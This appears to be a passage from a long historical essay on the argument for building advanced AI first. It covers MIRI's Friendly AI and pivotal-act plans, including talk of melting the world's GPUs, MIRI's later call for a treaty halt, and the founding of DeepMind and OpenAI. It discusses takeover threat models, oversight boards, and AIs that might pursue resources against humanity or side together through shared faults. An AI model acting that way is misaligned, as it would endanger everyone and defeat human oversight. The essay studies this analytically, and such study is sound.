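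Muehlhauser saw a draft and said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing. The institute's main defence was that trying to build a Friendly AI, however hard, was better than not trying, because otherwise an unfriendly one would almost certainly come first. Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools in the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He granted that tools might be somewhat safer, but said that calling a system a tool doesn't make its mathematics much easier to get right. A system administrator in the same discussion explained how tools turn into agents in his work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act without asking him. AI companies have since done much the same. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation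 that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI, but it doesn't answer his objection to launching an untested agent.

Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he met made a different argument. They said the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. He and Yudkowsky both rejected this. As in the entry model, high stakes don't show whether an action helps or harms.

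### The pivotal act

The Friendly AI of the early plan would have been a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own judgement for the good of humanity. In the mid-2010s MIRI's thinking moved towards a more modest "task AI", which would do one limited job and accept correction. That job would be a pivotal act to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The timeline traces the term "task AI" to June 2015. Eli Tyre, a commenter who followed MIRI's work, puts the change of aim at around 2016, but he isn't sure of the date.

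The reasoning begins with a careful team that has aligned its AI on the first critical try. The next developer can still make its own first try, with less care. If several more developers follow within a couple of years, as Yudkowsky expected, a single careless one is enough to cause the catastrophe. So the careful team must use its AI to stop the others. The AI should be able to do that and as little else as possible, because a limited job requires the team to specify less of what people value and leaves fewer ways for things to go wrong.

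The team also has to be first, with enough of a lead to be careful. It should be small, so that it can keep its discoveries from less careful developers, and it should be willing to abandon the system if it can't make the system safe. MIRI's 2017 strategy followed this logic. It called for the least capable aligned AI that could help develop technology to end the period of acute danger. People could then take their time over the harder problem of what goals a sovereign AI should have.

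The act had to be drastic. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls discussions there about melting all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, someone told her the act had to be "much bigger than that".

One weakness of the plan is that it needs a large lead. Taylor pointed out that limiting the AI would make it far less efficient, and that MIRI could accept this only because it expected a sudden leap in capability to put one project well ahead of the rest. If progress is gradual, as Paul Christiano expected, a less careful rival will have something stronger by the time the careful team is ready.

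A government that learned of the plan would also have good reason to seize the project or try to finish first. A group that can destroy every advanced chip can do a great deal else, and a government that came second would lose its own AI programme for good. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that kind of distrust leads every team to take less care. Keeping the plan secret avoids this, but then fewer people can check the team's work.

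Wei Dai raised a more practical problem. He wrote that if an AI burned all the GPUs, everyone would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. He said burning GPUs was only an illustration, not the act Yudkowsky had in mind, but he suspected that the real one had similar problems. For an act to work permanently, somebody would probably have to keep policing the world, which makes the question of control even harder.

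It isn't clear that MIRI ever planned to carry out such an act itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembers a different plan, which was to make progress on alignment, build up a research field and help the people making important decisions think more clearly. He sees a huge moral difference between trying to take over the world and publishing advice for whoever ends up building a powerful AI. But he can't rule out that MIRI planned to carry out a pivotal act itself during the four or five years when it kept most of its research confidential, and Taylor also thinks MIRI's intended role was ambiguous. The evidence that the institute meant to build the AI is therefore much stronger for the 2000s than for the period of the pivotal act.

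### Whether needing a Friendly AI meant building one

Defenders of the old plan often say it was worth trying in case alignment was easy, since nobody could have known how hard it would be. Wei Dai argued that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy. Humanity might need a Friendly AI before an unfriendly one, but that didn't mean a small team should set out to build it.

Wei Dai's first reason was that the team would have had to settle questions about the nature of morality that still divide philosophers, and then build its answers into the machine. Second, a small team might miss hidden safety problems. Even if there were none, the team could never be confident enough of that to justify a launch. A properly cautious team would therefore never launch, making the plan pointless, and a team that did launch would be reckless. Third, success would have given a few people power over the whole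 world, and most of the world would not have trusted them with it. Finally, he thought the plan predictably drew others into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it hard for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a list of faults couldn't refute the plan, because he had always understood the case for it to be that it was very bad but every other plan was even worse. Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI while investing in ways to make people more intelligent, such as embryo selection, until much cleverer researchers had grown up. One objection, in a longer reply, was that existing geniuses have done more to advance unfriendly AI than Friendly AI, and that more of them would probably lead to the same outcome sooner.

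That reply also argued that most of the faults are unavoidable. A large international project, like a CERN for AI, would also have to choose a moral philosophy and would overlook hidden problems. It would still put a few people close to enormous power and expose everyone to a danger that most had not accepted. If it waited for the world's consent, someone else would build the AI in the meantime. The reply separated the institute's plan to build AI from its warnings when it considered whether the institute had drawn others into the race. DeepMind's founders probably expected the institute to fail, so they can't have been in much of a hurry to beat it, but the warnings may well have brought advanced AI closer.

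Another participant said that no one should build AGI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided the team had a real solution and had checked it several times. Wei Dai answered that he would be more inclined to excuse MIRI if it had said the first part while it was pursuing its plans, but he couldn't remember it doing so. He rejected the whole statement because people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless. He also doubted that the team's checks would be reliable. In cryptography, published security proofs have been found years later to rest on wrong assumptions, even though the whole research community has good reason to look for mistakes. He argued that a small team working quickly and in secret would be less likely to find its own.

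Byrnes is right that the plan has to be compared with alternatives. But the claim that the plan's faults were unavoidable depends on premise 2 of the argument for building first, that someone will soon build the AI whatever anyone does. If people can delay the AI, they have time to check the work publicly and ask for consent. Wei Dai didn't show that delay was possible, but the institute could have done more to find out before settling on building.

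### The call for a halt

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had been doing in private had largely failed and that it was looking for a new plan. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, Yudkowsky announced that the new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard" (quoted in Jakub Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). A year later, he called in *Time* for a worldwide shutdown. During 2023 MIRI began putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it secure.

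Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took this case to a wide audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes no exception for careful builders. They compare alignment to building space probes, as Yudkowsky did again in 2026; to building nuclear reactors, in which a reaction can run away faster than people can respond; and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent searches for every gap. They conclude that humanity's present knowledge and skill are nowhere near enough. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists as one of the book's three explicit premises that all existing plans to prevent extinction are clearly doomed, a judgment that would also cover the institute's own earlier plans.

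Kraus, like Christiano, doubts there will be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. He also finds it implausible that society would reach superintelligence without becoming alarmed, since people would probably have seen job losses, scams and other disruption along the way. If he is right about this, Yudkowsky and Soares have some reason for hope, because a halt would need an alarmed public.

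In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes what the halt would involve. A treaty would restrict the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. It would have to apply everywhere, since a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in any other country. If a government defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, the other countries would have to be willing to destroy its illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other, because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war.

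He argues that nothing smaller would work. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to shut his company down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have used. Stopping 5 per cent of research would delay the end slightly but would not save 5 per cent of the people. He opposes violence against AI companies for the same reason, saying it would not stop AI and would lose the cause public sympathy.

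A treaty covering everyone would also avoid a problem described in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which is that criticism mostly discourages the most careful companies. But governments would have to agree to it, and the American government is more interested in winning the race. President Trump has opted for a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release, according to TVW, a broadcaster in Washington State.

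*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's attempt to explain the institute's position, says there is almost no chance that humanity will give up powerful AI. It says MIRI expects the halt to fail too, but considers it the least hopeless option. Yudkowsky reported one small success. When some people asked him about their proposal for a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill just as easily from a data centre abroad, and they later added restrictions on exporting chips.

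### The premise that changed

MIRI changed its policy because it lost confidence that any project, including its own, could succeed. The order of events supports this explanation, since MIRI gave up on its private research in 2020 and made a halt its main aim about three years later. The belief that there is only one try at alignment doesn't explain the change, because MIRI held it both before and after.

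In the entry model, suppose a careless developer has no chance of aligning its AI and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. Even if the careful developer is certain to win, its entry adds at most 0.01 to the chance of a good outcome, so it hardly matters who finishes first. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. "None of this makes a difference," he said, and the law should treat them all the same.

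Yudkowsky even accepts much of the companies' own reasoning. AI researchers tell themselves that if they resigned, others would take their places, and he agrees in his essay. People at a lab can take this as a reason to stay and work more carefully, but he sees it as a reason for a law that applies to everyone, because he doesn't think more careful work will be enough.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes a similar point about the wider field. People who expect superintelligence to go catastrophically wrong if competition continues much as it is now tend to work on stopping the race, while those who think a little effort on safety may be enough tend to work on making it go well. But one reply to the outsider's account of MIRI notes that a person can think disaster likely and still expect government involvement to make it likelier. Losing confidence explains why MIRI stopped wanting to build, but to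 ask for a treaty it also had to trust governments more than developers.

That also required some change to premise 2. In 2012 a commenter on Karnofsky's critique dismissed the idea of a law against dangerous AI. He thought that by 2080 a student with $200 would be able to buy enough computing power to build one, so people should think of Friendly AI as a defence to have ready in time. As late as 2022, Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI. The treaty he now proposes relies on large AIs currently needing huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. It would stop working if a student could build such an AI with $200 of computing power.

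MIRI hasn't decided that nobody should ever build a superintelligence. MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW that building one would go catastrophically wrong "with our current methods and our current understanding". *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that if one group did work out how to align AI, people who fear unaligned AI would want that group to win a race. MIRI also still wants to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Habryka calls its proposed international ban a pivotal act, carried out by governments without the help of a powerful AI. He suggests that a programme to make people more intelligent might follow the ban. Wei Dai recommended something similar to the institute in 2004.

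## DeepMind: the hope for a single careful project

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Yudkowsky, who by then thought that AGI could be fatal, helped them find their first major investor. Hassabis hoped that the world's best researchers would build AGI together in one project. With no rival close behind, they would have time to be careful.

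### An introduction to Peter Thiel

In 2010 few investors wanted to hear about AGI, because AI had been disappointing people for half a century. One exception was Peter Thiel, who funded the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a background in neuroscience, spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in *1843* magazine, that Hassabis really needed one minute with Thiel. In August 2010 Hassabis gave his talk, on using neuroscience to build AGI, and his opening slide was the first public mention of DeepMind.

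*Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, having decided well in advance to win him over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. The two accounts agree on Thiel's share and are consistent on the rest, so Yudkowsky and the conference probably helped DeepMind get its first large investment. DeepMind might have got the money without them, though, since Hassabis had planned the conversation for a year and might well have found another way to have it.

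Thiel wasn't looking for a careful developer. At the 2009 summit he had said that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, an explosion of machine intelligence following AGI, would take too long to arrive. Yudkowsky feared AGI, but he had introduced Thiel to a man who wanted to build it.

### Legg's Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a talk in London on machine superintelligence. His last slide was a forecast for the early 2020s called the Halloween scenario. Wood (2009) wrote it up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Desktop computers would perform a million billion calculations a second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be building brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times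 faster than the desktops. An almost human-level program running on one of these supercomputers might suddenly become superintelligent. Legg expected nobody to have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

The slide contains most of the premises of the one-shot argument, but Legg didn't conclude that a single careful team should build AGI first. In a blog post about funding safe AGI the same year, he wrote that the Singularity Institute seemed to trust only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design. He called this betting on "one horse" and expected it to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several teams, as a venture capital firm does, drop the ones that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

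That plan leaves much of the safety work until there is a design to work on, which is sensible if progress is gradual. In the Halloween scenario, though, very little time might pass between serious progress and superintelligence, and another organization might be the one to build it.

Legg kept talking about the danger after DeepMind was founded. NZEDGE's profile *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes his 2011 interview with LessWrong as very candid about the risks. At the end of that year he repeated his forecast for human-level AGI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average.

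### One project with time to spare

Hassabis wanted something closer to a single project to build advanced AI. In *The Infinity Machine*, a biography that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, Mallaby (2026) writes that Hassabis shared the assumption that such a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on the biography, quotes a passage in which Hassabis imagines gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy whom an army trains in space to fight an alien species.

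A project with no close rivals has more time to test and repair its AI. If it is 24 months ahead of everyone else, it can spend 18 months near the end on this work and still finish first. If a rival gets to within 6 months, the project must give up two-thirds of the work or risk losing. The project also has to know how far ahead it is, and a rival working in secret may be closer than it looks. In the entry model, a project working alone is the existing developer with no rivals, so it doesn't sacrifice care for speed.

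Even a project that keeps its lead still has to deal with the projects that come after it. Hassabis later made this point about Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was sure that AI could be built safely and that people would therefore build it that way. Hassabis asked what would stop half the world from building it unsafely, even if LeCun built it correctly. MIRI's answer to this problem was a pivotal act, while Hassabis hoped to bring the potential rivals into his own project.

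He tried this in August 2015, when Elon Musk hosted a meeting about DeepMind's safety at the headquarters of his rocket company, SpaceX. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also came. DeepMind described its plans, and within months Musk had helped found OpenAI as a competitor. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed and that believers in the singleton saw OpenAI's founding as "the Fall". A project that shares its plans to persuade potential rivals to join also gives that information to the ones who decline and go on to compete with it.

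DeepMind would probably have attracted competitors anyway. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, wanted to buy it after watching its software play Atari games. In 2016 more than 200 million people watched its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Hodson counts favourable publicity among DeepMind's sources of leverage over Google, so the company had good reason to publicise its progress. But each success also gave others reason to think AGI might be worth pursuing. According to the reviewer, around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve with larger models and more computing power, and so it fell behind for a while.

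### What Google agreed to

Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies began bidding for researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had companies bid to hire him and two of his students. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with $44 million.

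Accounts differ on how far this forced Hassabis to sell. Metz and colleagues write that he decided he had no choice. Hodson says that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. According to the reviewer, Hassabis sold because he disliked fundraising and believed Google's promise of enough computing power.

The founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would have to oversee any AGI it built. Facebook offered the founders more money but wouldn't accept the conditions. Google did, and bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million or $650 million, depending on the account. Besides safety, the founders had another reason to prefer Google, since Hassabis thought Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality.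 Taking the lower offer didn't mean slower progress, because the sale also brought them the computing power they wanted.

Hodson revealed that the two companies had also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to one of his sources, it gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that was created. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. This arrangement could protect the technology from a careless owner, but offered less protection from the founders' own mistakes.

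The board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk as host. In their negotiations with Google, the founders wanted safety to be "trustless", as Hassabis put it to Mallaby, so that it wouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Suleyman pressed hardest for a board. Hassabis eventually gave up on the idea. He told Mallaby that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that a safety charter written years in advance would probably draw its lines in the wrong places. Asking for either also implied that DeepMind didn't trust Google. He decided to earn Google's trust instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

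A smaller experiment in oversight went badly around the same time. In 2016 Suleyman set up an independent panel to review DeepMind's work with British hospitals, which involved patients' records. One member, Mike Bracken, asked whether the panel could have the powers of a company's non-executive directors. According to Hodson, Suleyman scoffed, though DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Bracken quit in December 2017, worried that the panel was mostly for show. Its chair, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying that members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the whole health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

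Hassabis may be right that boards fail under pressure, but his alternative depends on the right person being involved in the decisions and having enough influence over them. In August 2026 he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes the memos that announced the change. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that the company had to accelerate, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the unit, called for "absolute intention and velocity". If Hassabis is right about how close AGI is, this is the stage at which a single careful project would have slowed down. But Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it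 had no lead that would let it slow down without falling behind.

### The case against a moratorium

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Hassabis refused to sign it, although he had warned about recklessness a few months earlier. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalls him comparing some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

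Hassabis gave his reasons in an interview in chapter 18 of Mallaby's biography. He said that only the people who signed would stop, whereas a useful pause would have to cover the whole world, including China, and somebody would have to monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. If chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium on AI, he argued, a gifted programmer in his parents' garage would end up with a home computer as powerful as a data centre. The few leading developers now all know each other, but after such a moratorium the world would be "beholden to random actors".

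Researchers call this problem a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that would let AI improve suddenly once someone used it. Legg's Halloween scenario involved a similar danger, in which promising software suddenly got access to much faster machines. Hassabis's preference for a few developers who know each other keeps part of the hope behind a single project, since a small group might still agree to be careful.

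The letter had already addressed his first objection. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, covering all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to one quickly. So the disagreement is about whether governments could make that work. On China, the reviewer, like Yudkowsky, points to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. He also finds that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's other main founder, seem to have started the race for reasons unrelated to China.

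His second objection concerns a ten-year moratorium, but the letter asked for a minimum of six months, in which chips would improve much less. A long moratorium could also cover chips, as Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would. Even if it didn't, everything else probably wouldn't carry on as normal, because a ban on the largest AI projects would remove some of the demand that pays for better chips. Mallaby treats Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the letter as indirect support for Hassabis, but Yudkowsky refused because he wanted governments to go much further.

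Hassabis asked how a moratorium would advance safety. One answer is that it would give people ten more years to work on alignment, though without newer models to study. His objection is strongest against a long pause that doesn't address hardware and then simply ends. A government could respond by designing the moratorium better.

### Ambition, rivals and second chances

Hassabis's scientific ambition is easy to document. A Go master who taught him at Cambridge remembers that at 20 he already had a plan for what he needed to do before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. About 19 years before AlphaGo's success, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. According to *Book review*, Mallaby portrays him as wanting to understand reality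 better than Newton and Einstein did, and as identifying with the hero of *Ender's Game*. These motives could have led him to found DeepMind even if he had thought AGI perfectly safe.

Metz and colleagues write that the founders also believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. This is premise 4 of the argument for building first, but it is the reporters' summary, published thirteen years later. A more specific story comes from about 2012, when Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk soon invested in DeepMind. The remark suggests that Hassabis could imagine a disaster nobody would escape, though it was also a good pitch to a potential investor.

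Fear of rivals explains DeepMind's sale to Google better than it explains the founding. Legg expected many groups to be working on AGI by the 2020s, but few were when DeepMind was founded in 2010.

There is little evidence that the founders reasoned from having only one try. The Halloween scenario comes closest, but its author rejected the idea of a single project, which Yudkowsky's institute had drawn from similar fears. In these accounts, neither Legg nor Hassabis says around the time of the founding that a first failure would be final. Hassabis later told Mallaby that developers might find AI much easier to control than they had expected as they built more of it, and that people handling a technology with unknown consequences had to be adaptable. These remarks suggest that he expected to learn along the way, but they are weak evidence of what he believed in 2010.

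He also said things would probably go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes a June 2026 event where he said that AGI was arriving in the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He worried about a race to the bottom among the leading labs and asked for regulation that could keep up with them.

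## OpenAI's founding: a rival to Google

When Elon Musk hosted DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX in August 2015, he had already agreed to help start a competitor. On 24 June, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had emailed him a plan for a lab that would "create the first general AI", and Musk had replied "Agree on all". They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with themselves as co-chairs.

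The emails became public because the founders fell out. Musk left the board in 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of turning a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. *OpenAI email archives*, a transcription on LessWrong, covers much of the correspondence, and its compiler checked each message. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises the exhibits as the court released them.

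The founders' writings from 2015 are better evidence of their motives than their testimony to a jury in 2026, when Musk needed to present the founding as an act of charity and OpenAI to portray him as a jealous competitor. But the earlier writings aren't neutral either, because Altman was seeking support from Musk, who was very rich and feared AI, and both men were soon writing to impress recruits.

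### Altman's proposal

In the first message of the correspondence, on 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like rewards if it worked. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the same wording. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

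Altman made most of the argument for building first in three sentences. He stated premise 2, that someone will build the AI whatever anyone else does, without giving a reason. He also asked whether AI could be stopped for good, when he needed only to ask whether it could be delayed. A permanent stop may well be impossible, but a delay of ten or twenty years might still have been worth more than another lab.

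The word "first" implies premise 3, that the first builder settles the outcome. Premise 4 is reduced to an objection to one company. "Someone other than Google" could be almost anybody, and Altman did not claim that his team would be more careful or explain what Google would do wrong. Premise 1, that a failure of alignment would be final, is missing.

Objecting to Google owning AGI can justify entering the race even if the new lab is no safer. The entry model includes only whether the AI is aligned, but a founder may also care who owns an aligned one. Suppose Altman thought an aligned AGI would be worth 1 if a non-profit owned it and 0.5 if Google did, and that each lab had a 0.30 chance of aligning its AGI. If Google races alone, the expected value is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the non-profit enters with an even chance of winning, an aligned AGI is worth 0.75 on average. Even if the added hurry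 lowers the chance of alignment to 0.25, the expected value is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. By his own standards he should enter, although doing so makes alignment less likely.

### The essays of early 2015

About three months before that email, Altman had published two essays on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he described it as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He didn't expect a machine to be malicious, but thought it might wipe people out to get the resources they use while pursuing some other goal. He recalled from his student days in an AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", though it might also be gradual, and that people might not be able to survive it.

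In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman then asked governments to regulate. He thought what happened with the first such system would be very important, and he wanted safeguards during development because a bug could be disastrous. Developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection, get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted this would prevent anything except accidents. He also wanted the first system to harm nobody, and to detect other systems under development but take no further action, which is almost the reverse of a pivotal act. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine.

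These essays come closer to a one-shot view than anything in his emails to Musk, and he wrote them before he had a lab to promote. He thanked people who knew the argument well for reading drafts. They included Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, as well as Karnofsky and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser, who had taken opposite sides in the 2012 dispute about building a Friendly AI.

Altman called for regulation in the essays, but by May he was proposing to build AI. He didn't explain the change to Musk. In June they had a letter calling for regulation, and Altman advised waiting until the lab was under way before releasing it. He may have lost faith in governments, or he may have found the lab more exciting than regulation.

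The planned safeguards also changed. In October Altman proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In a November email that OpenAI has since published, he planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Both measures applied to release, whereas the essay's safeguards applied during development. A vote on release may come too late if an AI can overpower its makers.

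### Musk, Page and DeepMind

Musk, by contrast, told the jury that the idea for OpenAI took shape after a heated argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, he testified that Page dismissed his worries about safety and called him "a speciesist for being pro-human". In a *New York Times* account, which a commenter quotes under *OpenAI email archives*, the two men argued late at night at a party. Page described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources, with the best one winning. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates the argument to 2013.

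Musk also testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI. He and Altman may have discussed it earlier, but in the published correspondence Altman proposes it and Musk's first reply is lukewarm. The quarrel better explains why Musk agreed than how the project began.

If the story is accurate, Page was worse than a careless owner, since he didn't much mind which kind of intelligence won. In the emails, though, Musk complains mostly about DeepMind and Hassabis, who feared superintelligence himself. Musk saw the single project that Hassabis hoped for as the danger. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The following February he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

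In the November email, Musk also wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". Fear of extinction gave him a reason to act, but the action he chose was designed to stop one lab from having all the power. His decision therefore only resembles the move from fear to building that the one-shot argument is supposed to explain.

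On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers. The founders responded by adding $100,000 to each founding researcher's $175,000 salary. Musk soon told Brockman to offer recruits still more, warning that otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

The bidding war for researchers doesn't show that anybody took less care, but Musk also wanted a high sense of urgency and a significant result within six to nine months. In December 2016, a year after the founders made OpenAI a non-profit, Musk, their main backer, told colleagues at his company Neuralink that this might have been a mistake because people at OpenAI felt less urgency. The founders had chosen that structure to free the research from financial pressure.

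Musk had some idea that the plan might backfire. When he wrote to Nvidia's chief executive in April 2016 to ask for an early supercomputer, he said he hoped OpenAI wasn't "paving the road to hell with good intentions". In July 2026, when he owned one of OpenAI's competitors, he told the editor of *The Economist* that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

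### Giving AI to everyone

OpenAI sought to avoid the danger of one dominant AI by spreading the technology widely. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this idea in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a nuclear weapon that people could build at home, but that would destroy the hemisphere if they made any mistake. In his scenario, the world's elites are pleased that no country can monopolise such weapons, so they send instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

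Altman had argued in an interview, which also appears in the Future of Life Institute's reprint of the essay, that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, but thought nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Alexander complained that both sides kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave.

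His complaint identifies the problem with combining openness and a one-shot view. Spreading power guards against a bad owner, but it also lets more people make the first critical try. If ten developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of aligning their AI, and any failure is final, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35 per cent. Altman's many AIs would help if most were aligned and none could win before the others responded. A strict believer in one try doubts both conditions. AIs built by similar methods might also share a fault and could then end up on the same side, as in Carlsmith's coordination and correlation advantages.

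The founders heard this objection within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a message, with a link to Alexander's essay, warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The archive hides the sender's name, but Techyes' *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial*, a later copy of Field's list, identifies him as Hassabis.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very suddenly. He argued that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous who had enormous amounts of hardware to build unsafe AI. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that sharing the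 science was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it attracted recruits. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever took the one-shot scenario seriously enough to plan around it. But his plan requires OpenAI to know when it is getting close to building advanced AI, and Altman had warned that progress might suddenly become extremely fast. OpenAI also cannot withdraw research that rivals have already read. The exchange weakens Musk's later case. He told the jury that he had wanted an open-source counterweight to Google, but three weeks after the launch he had accepted a much more limited kind of openness.

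In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI might be making things worse if it kept publishing but couldn't seriously compete with Google, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. In the entry model, a newcomer like this has a very small p but still adds to the danger.

### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever wrote in July that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", the plainest statement of premise 3 in the emails. The founders began to plan a company that could raise money, and had to decide who would control it.

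Brockman and Sutskever proposed that Musk hold 51.2 per cent of the shares and that they and Altman hold 11 per cent each. Musk told them they were pushing too hard. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though this would change quickly as the board grew, perhaps to sixteen people "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

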